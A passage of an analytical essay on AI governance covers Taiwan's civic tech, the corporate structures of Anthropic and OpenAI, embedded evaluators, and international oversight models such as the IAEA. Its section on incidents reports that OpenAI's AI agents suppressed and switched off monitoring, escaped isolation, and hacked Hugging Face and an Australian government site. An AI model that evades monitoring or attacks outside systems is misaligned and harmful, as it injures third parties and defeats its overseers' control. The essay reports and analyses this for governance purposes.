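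For companies, Taiwan's AI regulator is still close to the Absent type. Unlike the White House accord, the act gives ministries a legal deadline, January 2028, to fill the gaps. If they have produced principles and checklists but few enforceable rules by then, Taiwan will have a Paper regulator inside an otherwise capable state. The broadcasting regulator began in June 2026 with guidance on disclosing AI-made content, according to Focus Taiwan's *Broadcast media regulator issues guidelines on AI-generated content* (2026).

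### Did state and society grow together?

The best evidence that state and society built technical skill together comes from the pandemic. In February 2020 the government published pharmacies' stocks of face masks almost as they changed, and volunteer programmers mapped the data. The state could have built one map itself, but the volunteers produced many within days. Officials later counted more than 10 million users, in a country of 23 million. Cofacts, a g0v project, similarly lets volunteers answer rumours that people forward to it. Weyl and Tang cite research that such systems respond faster than professional fact-checkers and about as accurately.

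The state also gained new powers over individuals in the same emergency. It used phone signals as an "electronic fence" to check that people stayed in quarantine. Lee and Kuo (2024) discuss the question this raised of whether Taiwan was becoming a "biosurveillance state".

Society could also stop the government. The interior ministry planned to replace paper identity cards with digital ones, and in November 2020 the Taiwan Association for Human Rights led a lawsuit over data protection. Biometric Update's *Taiwan digital ID delayed until privacy regulation passes* reports that the government postponed the cards until it had a suitable privacy law. In 2022 the constitutional court ruled that people must be able to keep their national health insurance records out of research databases.

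These checks came through lawsuits, and vTaiwan itself has done less well. Jason Hsu, a former legislator who helped create it, said that the government had not used it for any major decision since 2018, and that legislators did not take it seriously because they could ignore its results. Noveck quotes him in *Was vTaiwan such a big flop, after all?* and compares vTaiwan with Madrid's online platform, where only one of 28,000 proposals became policy. *vTaiwanは2025年現在は政府支援を受けていない* (2025) notes that by 2025 vTaiwan was run entirely by volunteers, without direct government support.

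Even when vTaiwan was busy, it worked on an issue only if the government agreed to take part, so officials could keep an unwelcome subject off the agenda without ever rejecting a result. The discouragement effect helps explain vTaiwan's decline, since volunteers have less reason to spend months on a consultation when legislators are unlikely to use the results.

The participation figures also need care. Weyl and Tang say vTaiwan had about 200,000 users at its peak and held 28 consultations, 80 per cent of which led to legislative action. If all 28 had attracted as many voters as the Uber case, the total would still be under 50,000, so most of the 200,000 probably never voted. The Computational Democracy Project's *vTaiwan* says more than half the population has interacted with Join. A machine-written summary of a Japanese team's visit, *Yasuno Team Taiwan Debriefing*, puts Join's registered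 users at about 7 per cent and says many people on the street had never heard of it. The summary also suggests that the work lost support when Tang changed jobs, which is plausible but needs a better source.

Technical skill is also unevenly spread. *Taiwan's looming AI literacy gap risks fueling misinformation* (Chuang, 2026) reports that Academia Sinica, the national academy, warned in July 2026 that many people may lack the knowledge to judge whether AI-generated information is true. A few thousand skilled volunteers can make society look more technically skilled than most of its members are.

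Party conflict has since tested Taiwan more than any consultation has. After the 2024 elections, one party held the presidency and its opponents controlled parliament. In December 2024 parliament required at least ten constitutional judges to hear a case. Only eight were in office, so the court was left largely unable to work. Campaigners then forced recall votes on 31 opposition legislators in July and August 2025, and lost every one. In December 2025 five judges struck down the rule, and the opposition refused to accept their decision. The same month, parliament scheduled a May 2026 vote on impeaching the president, though the opposition was well short of the two-thirds it needed.

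The AI act passed during this conflict with support from both sides. AI CERTs, a training company, reports that the parties disagreed over whether the law should name a lead agency, and that legislators added the science council against the digital ministry's preference. Polis was designed for disputes in which most people have not yet chosen a side, so it is of little use when two parties are fighting over who controls the courts.

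The threat from China makes it harder to conclude that state and society in Taiwan strengthened each other. The 2014 occupation began over a trade agreement with China, and the new risk framework lists "cognitive warfare", meaning attempts by a hostile power to manipulate public opinion. A constant outside threat gives officials a reason to build capacity and citizens a reason to organise, so both could grow without either strengthening the other. It also gives the government an unusual reason to work with its critics. The threat cannot be the whole explanation, because a study published by Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs finds that civic technologists have influenced digital policy in Japan and South Korea too.

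The government that ruled Taiwan under martial law from 1949 to 1987 built a capable bureaucracy long before anyone could safely contest it. This is closer to Fukuyama's sequence, in which a capable state comes first, than to a race between state and society as equals. Society caught up through decades of protest and elections, and g0v joined near the end.

### What transfers to frontier AI

Taiwan regulates how people use AI and has no leading frontier developer to inspect. UA.News' *Taiwan seeks mechanism to pay authors for AI training content* reports that in September 2026 the government's collection of text for training Taiwanese models held 3.3 billion tokens, the word fragments that models learn from. Meta trained its Llama 3 models on more than 15 trillion tokens in 2024, about 4,500 times as many. The Taiwanese collection supplements other data, so the comparison gives only a rough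 sense of the difference in scale.

The lesson from Uber applies only partly to frontier AI. Uber's cars were on Taiwan's roads, so the government could fine the company until it complied. A foreign laboratory could train a dangerous model without ever selling it in Taiwan. Taiwan's main leverage over frontier AI is its chip industry, which makes most of the world's advanced processors. But a decision to cut off a customer would involve foreign governments and trade secrets, which would be hard to handle in an open consultation.

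Tang argues that giving every country its own computing power is not enough to democratise AI if Silicon Valley or Beijing still controls the models and their values, and wants AI to help people listen to one another and coordinate. Tang also thinks no ministry can monitor millions of AI agents, so cooperatives, charities and other bodies outside both the state and the profit-seeking market should audit and red-team AI systems. In Taiwan, Tang says, "we do not talk about future extinction risk", because people are more worried about present-day fraud.

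That focus explains much of Taiwan's success. Fraud victims can describe what happened to them, and the government can see within months whether a law has helped. But nobody can learn to prevent a catastrophe by trial and error, and 450 randomly chosen people cannot tell whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon. Outside auditors could, but only if a law gave them access to the model, and Taiwan's act does not.

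An assembly could still decide questions that experts have no special right to answer, such as how much risk is acceptable and who should pay when something goes wrong. Frontier developers have begun to try this. Gelauff notes that Anthropic used Polis with about a thousand Americans to draft principles for a language model. But Anthropic ran the process, so it chose the starting statements and could decide what to do with the answers.

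An AI regulator that borrowed from Taiwan would therefore do better to copy the participation officers and the duty to answer petitions than the software. It could also go further than vTaiwan by letting a court order it to respond when it ignores an assembly's recommendation. Such a rule would have given vTaiwan's volunteers some protection against a change of minister.

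## Can the framework be applied to AI companies?

Acemoglu and Robinson's model counts companies as part of society. But a frontier AI developer, like a state, has leaders, rules and people who live with its decisions, so one can ask who could make it stop. Anthropic consulted Americans on its model's principles but could have ignored their answers, and a government that consulted its citizens this way would not be accountable to them.

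Chesterman (2026) argues in *Silicon Sovereigns* that AI is moving economic power, and increasingly political power, from governments to companies, which is a reason to ask whether the framework applies to them. Machine learning research began in publicly funded universities, but by 2022 companies were releasing all but three of the dozens of significant models that Stanford's AI Index tracked.

### A company as a small state

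A frontier developer's capacity includes both what its models let it do to other people and its control over those models, meaning whether its managers know what a model is doing and can stop it. A company can be strong in one and weak in the other. According to the Associated Press article *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), OpenAI reported in October that AI agents working inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and switch monitoring off.

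An AI company's "society" is everyone who might make it change course. Employees know the most about the company and are hard to replace. Users can cancel, investors can withhold money, and journalists can publish what they learn. Governments are included too, although they are the state in the original theory. These groups often want different things. An investor may want a model released sooner, while an engineer wants another month of tests.

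| Type | Company's control over its models | Outsiders' control over the company |
|---|---|---|
| Despotic | Managers can stop any model | Nobody can overrule or replace the managers |
| Paper | The safety policy exists, but staff cannot tell whether models comply | The board has powers it never uses |
| Absent | The company publishes its models, and anyone can run or alter them | Users set their own rules |
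| Shackled | Managers can stop any model | Outsiders can find out about a danger and force a halt |

OpenAI's crisis in November 2023 shows how much power employees have. The board of the non-profit that controlled OpenAI dismissed the company's chief executive, Sam Altman. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to move to Microsoft, and Altman was back within five days. The board had the legal right to remove him but could not make its decision hold. In this case the staff were the organised society, and they sided with the ruler, Altman, against the board that was supposed to restrain him. Many also had money at stake, since a planned sale of employees' shares depended on the company's survival.

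### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a type of company whose directors must weigh shareholders' profits against the interests of people the company affects and a stated public purpose. Under Delaware law, only shareholders can sue to enforce this duty. In a listed company, they need to hold 2 per cent of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. Someone harmed by a model could sue over the injury, but could not sue to enforce the directors' duty without buying shares.

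Anthropic's main internal check is the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document it filed before selling shares to the public, the Trust elects and can remove a majority of the board. The seven co-founders will have 50.1 per cent of the votes on most other matters, including the election of the remaining directors. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* points out that the Trust cannot directly dismiss the chief executive, Dario Amodei. It would have to install directors willing to do so.

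The Trust's majority may depend on one seat. HeadTopics' *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust*, an unsigned summary of a news report, describes a board of seven. The Trust elects three directors, and other shareholders, led by the founders, elect three. The Trust nominates the seventh, but a committee that the founders are likely to control must approve that director's appointment or removal. The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that Anthropic is using an exemption from stock-exchange rules to put its president, Daniela Amodei, who is Dario's sister, on that committee.

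Even before the share sale, the Trust's majority was weaker in practice than on paper. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, reports that the Trust had four seats in early October, one of them vacant. That left three directors chosen by the Trust and three by shareholders, with the chief executive breaking any tie. The agreement that governs the Trust is not public, and the trustees choose their own successors.

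The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz concludes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026) that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust. He expects the founders to run Anthropic for as long as enough of them stay. Anthropic argues that this arrangement protects the company from investors who would sacrifice safety for profit, and it probably does. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* notes that public investors could not outvote the founders even if they bought every share on offer. But the arrangement also makes the founders harder to remove if they are the ones who compromise on safety.

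### OpenAI's foundation

OpenAI reorganised in October 2025. The OpenAI Foundation, a non-profit, now owns about a quarter of the shares in a public benefit corporation and appoints its directors. The foundation's safety committee can order the company to hold back a model. On safety questions, the company's directors must put its mission ahead of shareholders' financial interests.

These terms have an advantage over Anthropic's because OpenAI agreed to them with the attorneys general of Delaware and California, who had the power to challenge the reorganisation. Public officials therefore have grounds to object if the company breaks them. But when the new structure began, almost all of the foundation's directors, including Altman, also sat on the company's board, so they were largely overseeing themselves. The 2023 crisis also suggests that a committee that halted an important model would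 need the staff's support, whatever its legal powers.

### Safety policies and the withdrawn pledge

Both companies publish policies that state which dangerous abilities they test for and which safeguards they will then use. Anthropic's first policy, in 2023, promised to pause the training of more powerful models if its safeguards fell behind. A new version took effect on 24 February 2026. Semafor reported that month, in "Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development", that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

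The same reasoning appears in Critch's scenario, in which competition keeps any company from stopping alone. If a careful developer pauses while others continue, a less careful one may end up with the most advanced model. OpenAI's policy has had a similar exception since April 2025, which lets the company relax its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. But the race between companies is one of the main reasons to want a pause, so a pledge that lapses when the race is close will seldom apply when people need it.

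The pledge's removal also shows how little legal force such policies have. Anthropic's earlier policy let the board approve changes after consulting the Trust, so the Trust could object but not veto them. California's transparency law requires a large developer to follow its published policy, but lets the developer rewrite it if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. An official can therefore punish a company for secretly breaking a promise, but not for openly withdrawing it.

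Money makes a pause even harder. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion, which the company would struggle to pay for without new models to sell. According to NDTV Profit, Anthropic's filing does warn investors that its public purpose may lead it to delay or give up opportunities. But Mowshowitz thinks the filing as a whole plays down both the danger and how much Anthropic would give up to avoid it.

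### Who found out about the incidents

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July 2026. According to OpenAI's technical report, Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI worked out on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible. It announced this the next day. The public therefore learned of the attack from a company with no access to OpenAI's systems, before OpenAI knew its agents had caused it.

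The Associated Press reports that the agents used stolen credentials and a previously unknown software flaw. METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models, investigated with Redwood Research and reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack. OpenAI voluntarily let the two groups investigate. Hugging Face could have sued for documents, but a court case would have taken far longer than METR's roughly six weeks.

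California turned to compulsion on 16 November, when its attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI for creating a public nuisance and breaking the state's unfair competition law. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* quotes his claim that the attack was "only one of 80 known incidents". He alleges that OpenAI ignored or missed signs that agents were escaping. OpenAI replied that it had investigated openly and that every major AI laboratory had identified the same problem.

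Bonk (2026), in *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident*, reports that the state is seeking compulsory monitoring, secure testing and $2,500 for each violation. If the court counted each of the 80 incidents once, the penalty would be $200,000, a negligible sum for OpenAI. A court-enforced order on how the company tests its models would be a real shackle. The state also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the challenged practices, which could cost it much more than the penalty.

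OpenAI's agents also hacked an Australian government website, in a case involving Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* lists this among a wave of admissions that the Hugging Face attack set off, so the public learned of it after another victim had already drawn attention to OpenAI's agents. Australian police can investigate an intrusion into a government system, and the country's privacy regulator can demand documents from foreign companies that do business there. But the best evidence of what the agents did was probably on OpenAI's computers, and the police would normally need American help to seize it.

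In the framework's typology, OpenAI looked like a Paper Leviathan over its own agents that summer. It had rules about isolation and monitoring, but it learned that the agents had got round them by seeing the consequences. That is a harsh judgement to base on incidents alone, because a company that looks carefully will find and report more incidents than one that does not.

### Evaluators inside the building

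In September Amodei promised to place independent evaluators inside Anthropic, and Altman promised that evaluators at OpenAI would have "employee-like access". Companies had given outsiders access to unreleased systems before. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes the access it received in those months to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The new promise was continuous access to the company as well as its models.

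Apollo Research, in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), explains why outside testers need to work inside AI companies. Testers used to receive a finished model shortly before release, but the behaviour behind the Hugging Face attack appeared much earlier in development. Some of the worst dangers may come from models that a company uses only internally. The dangers also depend on the company's own procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every use of a model.

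Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving a METR team this access, and OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations a month later. The table compares METR's terms at Anthropic, as described in UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, with the terms Apollo Research sets out in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and in posts that Mowshowitz quotes.

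| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Team | Six researchers | Six people for four months |
| Access | Company laptops, office space, and tools like those of Anthropic's own risk teams | Selected models, training data and monitoring records |
| Talking to staff | Anthropic encourages staff to share information as they would with colleagues | Pre-approved staff; for others, Apollo must involve OpenAI first |
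| Publication | Anthropic cannot block it | Two reports; anything learned only from staff needs OpenAI's formal confirmation or independent proof |
| What the company can remove | Narrow categories, such as customer data and legal advice | Confidential information, but not findings merely because they are unfavourable |

Judging by these terms, Anthropic has largely kept its promise with METR. Its other arrangements are weaker. Evaluators at its lowest tier, including the biosecurity group SecureBio, need its permission to publish. Anthropic also named the consulting firm Accenture as an embedded evaluator and pays for its work, although the two already run a joint business. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* notes that a group of evaluators had argued against this kind of commercial tie.

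OpenAI has kept its promise only in part. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, as saying that no assessor can read the company's internal messages and only two seem able to talk to employees. The other assignments are narrow too. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of the company's own alignment tests, and Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models, will report mainly to OpenAI's researchers. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), Mowshowitz welcomes the programme because OpenAI started it voluntarily, but finds it falls short of Altman's pledge. OpenAI responds that no standard for such work exists yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other staff, and that it expects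 to deepen the relationships.

At both companies, an evaluator can publish a warning but cannot stop a model, and the company can decline to renew the arrangement. But Apollo won the right to explain publicly what it could not check, which lets readers tell a clean result from an incomplete one.

### What employees risk

Employees asked their companies for restraint in an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". The letter has no legal force, but managers who depend on scarce researchers have reason to read it. Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), a copy of a CNBC report, says that Amodei called for a slower pace after researchers had left Anthropic and warned about the technology. But he has not slowed down alone. Mowshowitz reads the share filing to mean that Anthropic will host evaluators on its own but will slow down only if the whole industry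 does.

Weeks before OpenAI announced its assessors, it dismissed three employees who worked on safety, saying they had broken its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators. Korbak had been the technical contact for the two groups that investigated the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI disputes their account, and outsiders cannot easily judge who is right. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were now afraid to speak. If so, the dismissals have also weakened the evaluators, because outsiders with limited access need insiders to tell them where to look.

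California law protects certain employee reports of danger, mainly those made to officials or to people inside the company with authority to act, so it may not cover a chat with a private evaluator. A rule that treated approved evaluators like officials would give staff more security than another letter.

### Where a company differs from a state

The biggest flaw in the analogy between AI companies and states is that states claim a monopoly on legitimate force and companies do not. OpenAI cannot tax anyone or imprison a critic. It can dismiss employees, but they can find other jobs, while a citizen of a despotic state may not be able to leave. "Despotic" is therefore a much milder charge against a company than against a government. The charge becomes more serious if hospitals, banks and ministries come to depend on one developer's models. The power to withdraw a service that people cannot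 do without would then fit Pettit's idea of dominance, a harm that someone else can impose at will.

Customers can also take their business elsewhere. In his 1970 book *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty*, the economist Albert Hirschman distinguished leaving an organisation from staying and complaining, and companies are usually more vulnerable to people leaving than states are. Anthropic's revenue grew by 45 per cent in the third quarter of 2026, slow by its recent standards, and Mowshowitz partly blames users' dislike of several models and the strength of a rival's. That is evidence that customers punish a worse product, but not much evidence about whether they punish a dangerous one. The people most at risk may also not be customers, and Hugging Face, for example, could not have protected itself by cancelling a subscription.

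Competition is another safeguard, but it may be a weak one. Customers can leave a developer for its rivals, but if only a handful of companies can train the most capable models, they have few alternatives. Those companies may all have the same weaknesses, as OpenAI's own defence against California implies. Competition also gives each company a reason to drop safeguards that slow it down. Unlike the Red Queen race between state and society, a race between companies produces more capable models without making employees or the public better able to restrain the companies.

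Finally, a state can override a company, as in California's lawsuit, but no comparable authority stands over a state. This power is less dependable when the government needs the company. Chesterman writes that corporate lawyers have badly outmatched government ones in competition and copyright cases, and that governments outside the EU have been wary of new AI laws for fear of losing a competitive advantage. An official who orders a model withdrawn may also be switching off software that her own department uses.

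### When company and state merge

Chesterman compares the technology companies with the East India Company, which by his account controlled half of world trade in the early nineteenth century and had its own army. He grants that today's companies lack that kind of power, though he thinks their cultural and political influence is arguably greater. The East India Company's history is also a warning about partnership with a government. In 1765 the company gained the right to collect Bengal's taxes, and from 1767 it paid the British government £400,000 a year. It kept collecting taxes during the Bengal famine of 1769 and 1770, which killed at least a million people. Parliament, which should have restrained the company, had a share in the income. It began to supervise the company seriously only in 1773, when the company was close to bankruptcy and needed a loan.

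The formal model shows why a merger between companies and the government does so much damage. Suppose that state and society both have a strength of 0.7, and that 0.25 of society's strength comes from companies that can defy the government. With the costs from the earlier simulation, both sides grow to full strength. If those companies join the government instead, society drops to 0.45 and the state rises to 0.95. The gap is twice the companies' strength because society loses it and the state gains it. At a gap of 0.5, as in the earlier policing example, society eventually gives up. The numbers are invented, and real companies rarely change sides completely.

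A merger can happen without a law or an announcement, as the telegraph companies' secret cooperation with the NSA showed. An AI company could likewise let a security service use its models in ways its published policy forbids, while officials overlooked the company's accidents. Each side would then hold secrets that could ruin the other, so neither would have much reason to speak. This arrangement would help someone planning the kind of AI-enabled coup that Forethought describes, because the people best placed to notice the plot would already be part of the arrangement.

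The United States in 2026 offers evidence in both directions. Chesterman notes that Donald Trump seated technology leaders ahead of his cabinet at his inauguration and briefly gave Elon Musk, who owns an AI company, an office beside the White House. According to The Standard, Anthropic's committee on safety and risk consists of two board members, one of whom is a former official in Trump's White House. Neither fact proves collusion, and a company that takes safety seriously may need people who understand government.

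Companies and the government have also opposed each other. In February 2026 Anthropic refused to let the Defense Department use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. The department labelled the company a supply chain risk, and Anthropic sued. Here a private company acted as part of society and contested the state, as Acemoglu and Robinson's model assumes. Having founders who answer to nobody arguably helped, since ordinary shareholders might have told them to take the contract. But citizens had no part in the decision, and another developer could have accepted the terms Anthropic refused.

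If Washington and the largest developers did become partners, some outsiders could still hold them to account. California's voters elect their attorney general, who did not need the president's permission to sue OpenAI, though Congress could take that power away by overriding state law. Private plaintiffs could still sue in federal court, but they would first need to learn that something had gone wrong. Foreign regulators could demand answers from a company that wanted to sell in their markets, though an American government that relied on the company might well retaliate on its behalf.

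## Can state and society be balanced internationally without a world state?

Acemoglu and Robinson place single countries on their diagram, but an AI system can harm people in a country that had no say in its development. OpenAI's agents hacked an Australian government website, and Australians cannot vote for the officials who supervise OpenAI. Even if the United States reached the corridor, its courts and voters would mainly protect Americans. Bostrom's answer is global governance strong enough to make states cooperate, but a world state might be the worst government to lose control of, because nobody could flee from it and no foreign rival could oppose it.

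### Who acts as the state, and who as society?

No international body has an army or a tax office of its own. The UN Charter called for agreements that would make national forces available to the Security Council, but *Silicon Sovereigns* notes that no country has ever concluded one. Treaty bodies supply some capacity, such as inspectors, but most of it belongs to powerful states and the coalitions they lead. The United States can cut a country off from advanced chips within days, and no UN body can do anything similar.

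Internationally, society consists of national publics, scientists, campaign groups and weaker states, which have sometimes had influence. In 1958 the chemist Linus Pauling gave the UN a petition against nuclear tests signed by more than 9,000 scientists, and in 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed to stop testing above ground. American parents were by then worried about fallout in milk, so the campaign had the support of voters in a nuclear-armed country. In 2017, 122 countries voted for a treaty banning nuclear weapons, but no nuclear-armed country has joined it.

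Weaker states are even less represented in AI governance. Chesterman cites a UN advisory body that found that the seven rich countries of the G7 had joined all the leading international efforts it examined, while more than a hundred countries had joined none.

### Deudney's union of mutual restraint

In *Bounding Power* (2007), the political scientist Daniel Deudney argues that security means avoiding both anarchy, where no authority keeps order, and hierarchy, where order comes from subordination. These resemble the Absent and Despotic Leviathans. He says technology enlarges the area within which people have to avoid both. Nuclear weapons can reach any country, so he thinks political liberty now requires new kinds of global union and a "mutually restraining" world government.

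He has in mind an order looser than a world state, which he calls "negarchy", where the members restrain one another and no centre dominates them. His main example is the American Union from 1787 to 1861, which *The Philadelphian system* (2009, first published in 1995) examines. The founders feared that separate American states would arm against one another, as European ones did, and that standing armies would then end liberty at home. They formed a union but kept its army small, left militias to the states and let the branches of government block each other.

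That union ended in a civil war that killed more than 600,000 people. Its constitution also required free states to return people who had escaped from slavery, so governments can restrain one another and still leave people in a cage of norms. Reilly (2020), in *The Long View*, objects that Deudney gives geography too much weight and culture too little. The objection matters for AI because the American states, unlike the United States and China, shared a language and a legal tradition and had just won a war together. Mutual restraint also mostly stops governments from acting, but preventing an AI catastrophe would require somebody to enter a laboratory and examine a model.

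### Accountability without a world public

Grant and Keohane (2005), in *Accountability and Abuses of Power in World Politics*, ask who could hold such inspectors to account. By accountability they mean that some people have the right to hold others to a standard, judge whether they have met it and punish them if they have not. The judges are the people affected by a decision under the participation model, and those who granted the power under the delegation model. In a national election, voters fill both roles.

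An international institution may not answer to the people it affects. The World Bank answers to the governments that fund it, while its critics want it to answer to the poor people its loans affect. Grant and Keohane doubt that giving a vote to everyone affected could work, since anyone who buys petrol would then have a say in OPEC, the oil exporters' cartel. They also find no world public that could hold such a vote. In surveys from 70 countries in the 1990s, only 15 per cent of people identified mainly with their continent or the world.

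Some scholars conclude that international organisations are often more accountable than powerful states, because governments can cut an organisation's budget or remove its head. A powerful state that harms foreigners faces no comparable check. On this view, an AI treaty body might be easier to control than the United States acting alone.

But control by funders is mostly control by rich countries. Grant and Keohane accept that, because of how delegation works, officials who badly antagonise the US government have to leave the World Bank. The mechanisms they describe also operate after the fact, although fear of punishment can deter people beforehand. Checks and balances, which they say world politics lacks, instead require several parties to agree before anyone acts. These matter more for a catastrophe that nobody can undo. Buterin's plan to make AI chips depend on weekly signatures from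 three international bodies is a check of this kind.

### Ostrom's many authorities

The political scientist Elinor Ostrom, who shared the 2009 Nobel prize in economics, doubted that large problems always need one large authority. In the 1970s she and her colleagues found that small police forces around Indianapolis served their neighbourhoods at least as well as the big city force served similar ones. In *Governing the Commons* (1990) she described fishers at Alanya, in Turkey, who draw lots for fishing spots and move along one place each day. They need few officials, because a fisher who finds someone else in his spot has a strong reason to complain.

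Near the end of her life Ostrom applied the idea, which she called polycentric governance, to climate change. She thought cities, regions, companies and countries should all act without waiting for a world treaty, learning from one another and building trust. She acknowledged that some would free-ride and that polluters might move to places with weaker rules.

The comparison with climate agreements is weak because emissions add up across countries, while a failure in one country could be enough to cause some AI catastrophes. If 19 of 20 equally polluting countries halve their emissions, the world gets 95 per cent of the reduction it would get if all 20 did. But if each of 20 countries independently has a 95 per cent chance of stopping a catastrophic model within its borders, the chance that all of them succeed is only 36 per cent.

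Polycentric governance works better when several authorities watch the same company. If two regulators each catch 80 per cent of dangerous models, and their mistakes are unrelated, together they catch 96 per cent. California, the EU and Australia all have some claim on OpenAI, so some of this overlap already exists. But their mistakes will be related if they all rely on documents the company wrote.

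### The atomic plan of 1946

Governments have tried once to put a catastrophic technology under a single international authority. In March 1946 a US committee under Dean Acheson published a plan written by a panel of consultants that included the physicist Robert Oppenheimer. The consultants did not trust inspection alone because, if countries ran their own reactors and uranium plants, inspectors would have to prove that an official intended to make a bomb, and governments would resent and obstruct the inspectors.

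The Acheson-Lilienthal Report proposed an Atomic Development Authority that would own or control the world's uranium mines and run every dangerous plant. Countries could keep safer work, such as research with small reactors. An inspector who found a secret mine would not have to judge anyone's intentions, because owning the mine would itself break the rules. The authority would also spread its plants among countries, so that a government that seized the plants on its territory would know that others could seize theirs.

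Bernard Baruch, who presented the American plan to the UN in June, added that violators should face certain punishment and that no country could veto it. The United States would give up its bombs only after the controls were working. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed banning the bomb and destroying existing weapons first, and insisted on keeping the veto. Each government wanted the other to take the first risk. In December the UN's atomic commission approved the American plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan went no further. The Soviet Union tested a bomb in August 1949.

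The plan's main safeguards applied between governments. It gave miners and towns beside reactors no obvious way to contest what the authority did.

### The narrower agency

By 1953 the hope of international ownership had faded, and President Eisenhower proposed "Atoms for Peace", a plan to help countries with civilian nuclear technology if they renounced nuclear weapons. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) opened in 1957 to promote that technology and check that nobody diverted it to weapons. It now does most of its inspections under the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty. Countries without nuclear weapons promised to accept inspections, while the five that already had them kept them and accept inspections only voluntarily.

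The inspectors mainly count material. The agency treats 8 kilograms of plutonium as roughly enough for a first bomb, and it schedules its visits to notice in time if that much goes missing. In 1991, after the Gulf War, inspectors learned that Iraq had run a large secret weapons programme while passing its regular inspections, which covered only the sites it had declared. The agency then wrote a stronger agreement that lets inspectors visit other places at 24 hours' notice. The agreement is voluntary, and about 140 countries have brought it into force.

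All this is cheap. The agency's regular budget is a little over €400 million a year, and more than a third of it goes to inspections. A company with annual revenue of $20 billion takes in enough to cover a year of inspections in about three days.

Countries can refuse international nuclear oversight. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty. North Korea refused a special inspection by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in 1993, announced its withdrawal from the treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. Iran suspended cooperation with the IAEA in July 2025, after Israel and the United States bombed its nuclear sites. The IAEA can only report a violation to the Security Council, where each of the five permanent members, all nuclear powers, has a veto.

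Grant and Keohane list seven ways of holding power to account in world politics. Applied to the IAEA, they look like this:

| Mechanism | Who uses it on the IAEA | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical | The director general, over inspectors | Strong |
| Supervisory | A board of 35 governments | Strong |
| Fiscal | Member states, mainly rich ones | Strong |
| Legal | Courts, but the agency has immunity in most cases | Weak |
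| Market | Almost nobody, since it sells little | Weak |
| Peer | National laboratories and outside experts | Moderate |
| Reputational | Press and public, when reports come out | Moderate |

The International Atomic Energy Agency answers to governments much more than to the people it protects. It has still been independent enough to contradict its most powerful member, the United States, but could not restrain it. In March 2003 the agency's director general, Mohamed ElBaradei, told the Security Council that documents about Iraqi uranium purchases from Niger were not authentic. The United States invaded Iraq anyway, then tried and failed to prevent ElBaradei's reappointment in 2005.

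The IAEA is something like a Shackled Leviathan towards most countries and an Absent one towards the nuclear powers. An AI agency modeled on it would have a harder job because, as Chesterman points out, nuclear energy depends on specific materials, while AI is an amorphous set of techniques that are difficult to contain. Advanced chips are the closest equivalent to uranium, but counting them would not show what people run on them.

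### AI arrangements in December 2026

The United States and China started an AI dialogue in September. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two governments' official texts, which are almost identical, except that the White House calls the technology "super intelligence". Both governments promised to discuss its risks and benefits and to set up a channel for reporting incidents. On 10 November Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they also expected to exchange methods of testing models before release, according to ChinaTechNews' *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

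Neither side has said much about how the channel will work. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) notes that the public statements do not cover who would staff it or what would happen after an alert. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA (*US, China plan AI incident channel*) that both governments would first need rules requiring companies to report serious incidents to them. The United States has only state laws of this kind. A warning about the Hugging Face attack would have come late, because OpenAI took days to recognise that its own agents were probably responsible.

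The talks also depend on the two countries' trade relations. Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng lead them as part of the trade negotiations, as China's Ministry of Commerce explains in *商务部美大司负责人解读第八轮中美经贸磋商成果* (2026). On 16 November the United States tightened its limits on Chinese access to advanced chips, including chips rented in other countries. China's commerce ministry warned of countermeasures, according to The Straits Times' *China’s Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga*. A second round of the dialogue was still scheduled for 27 November, according to UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*.

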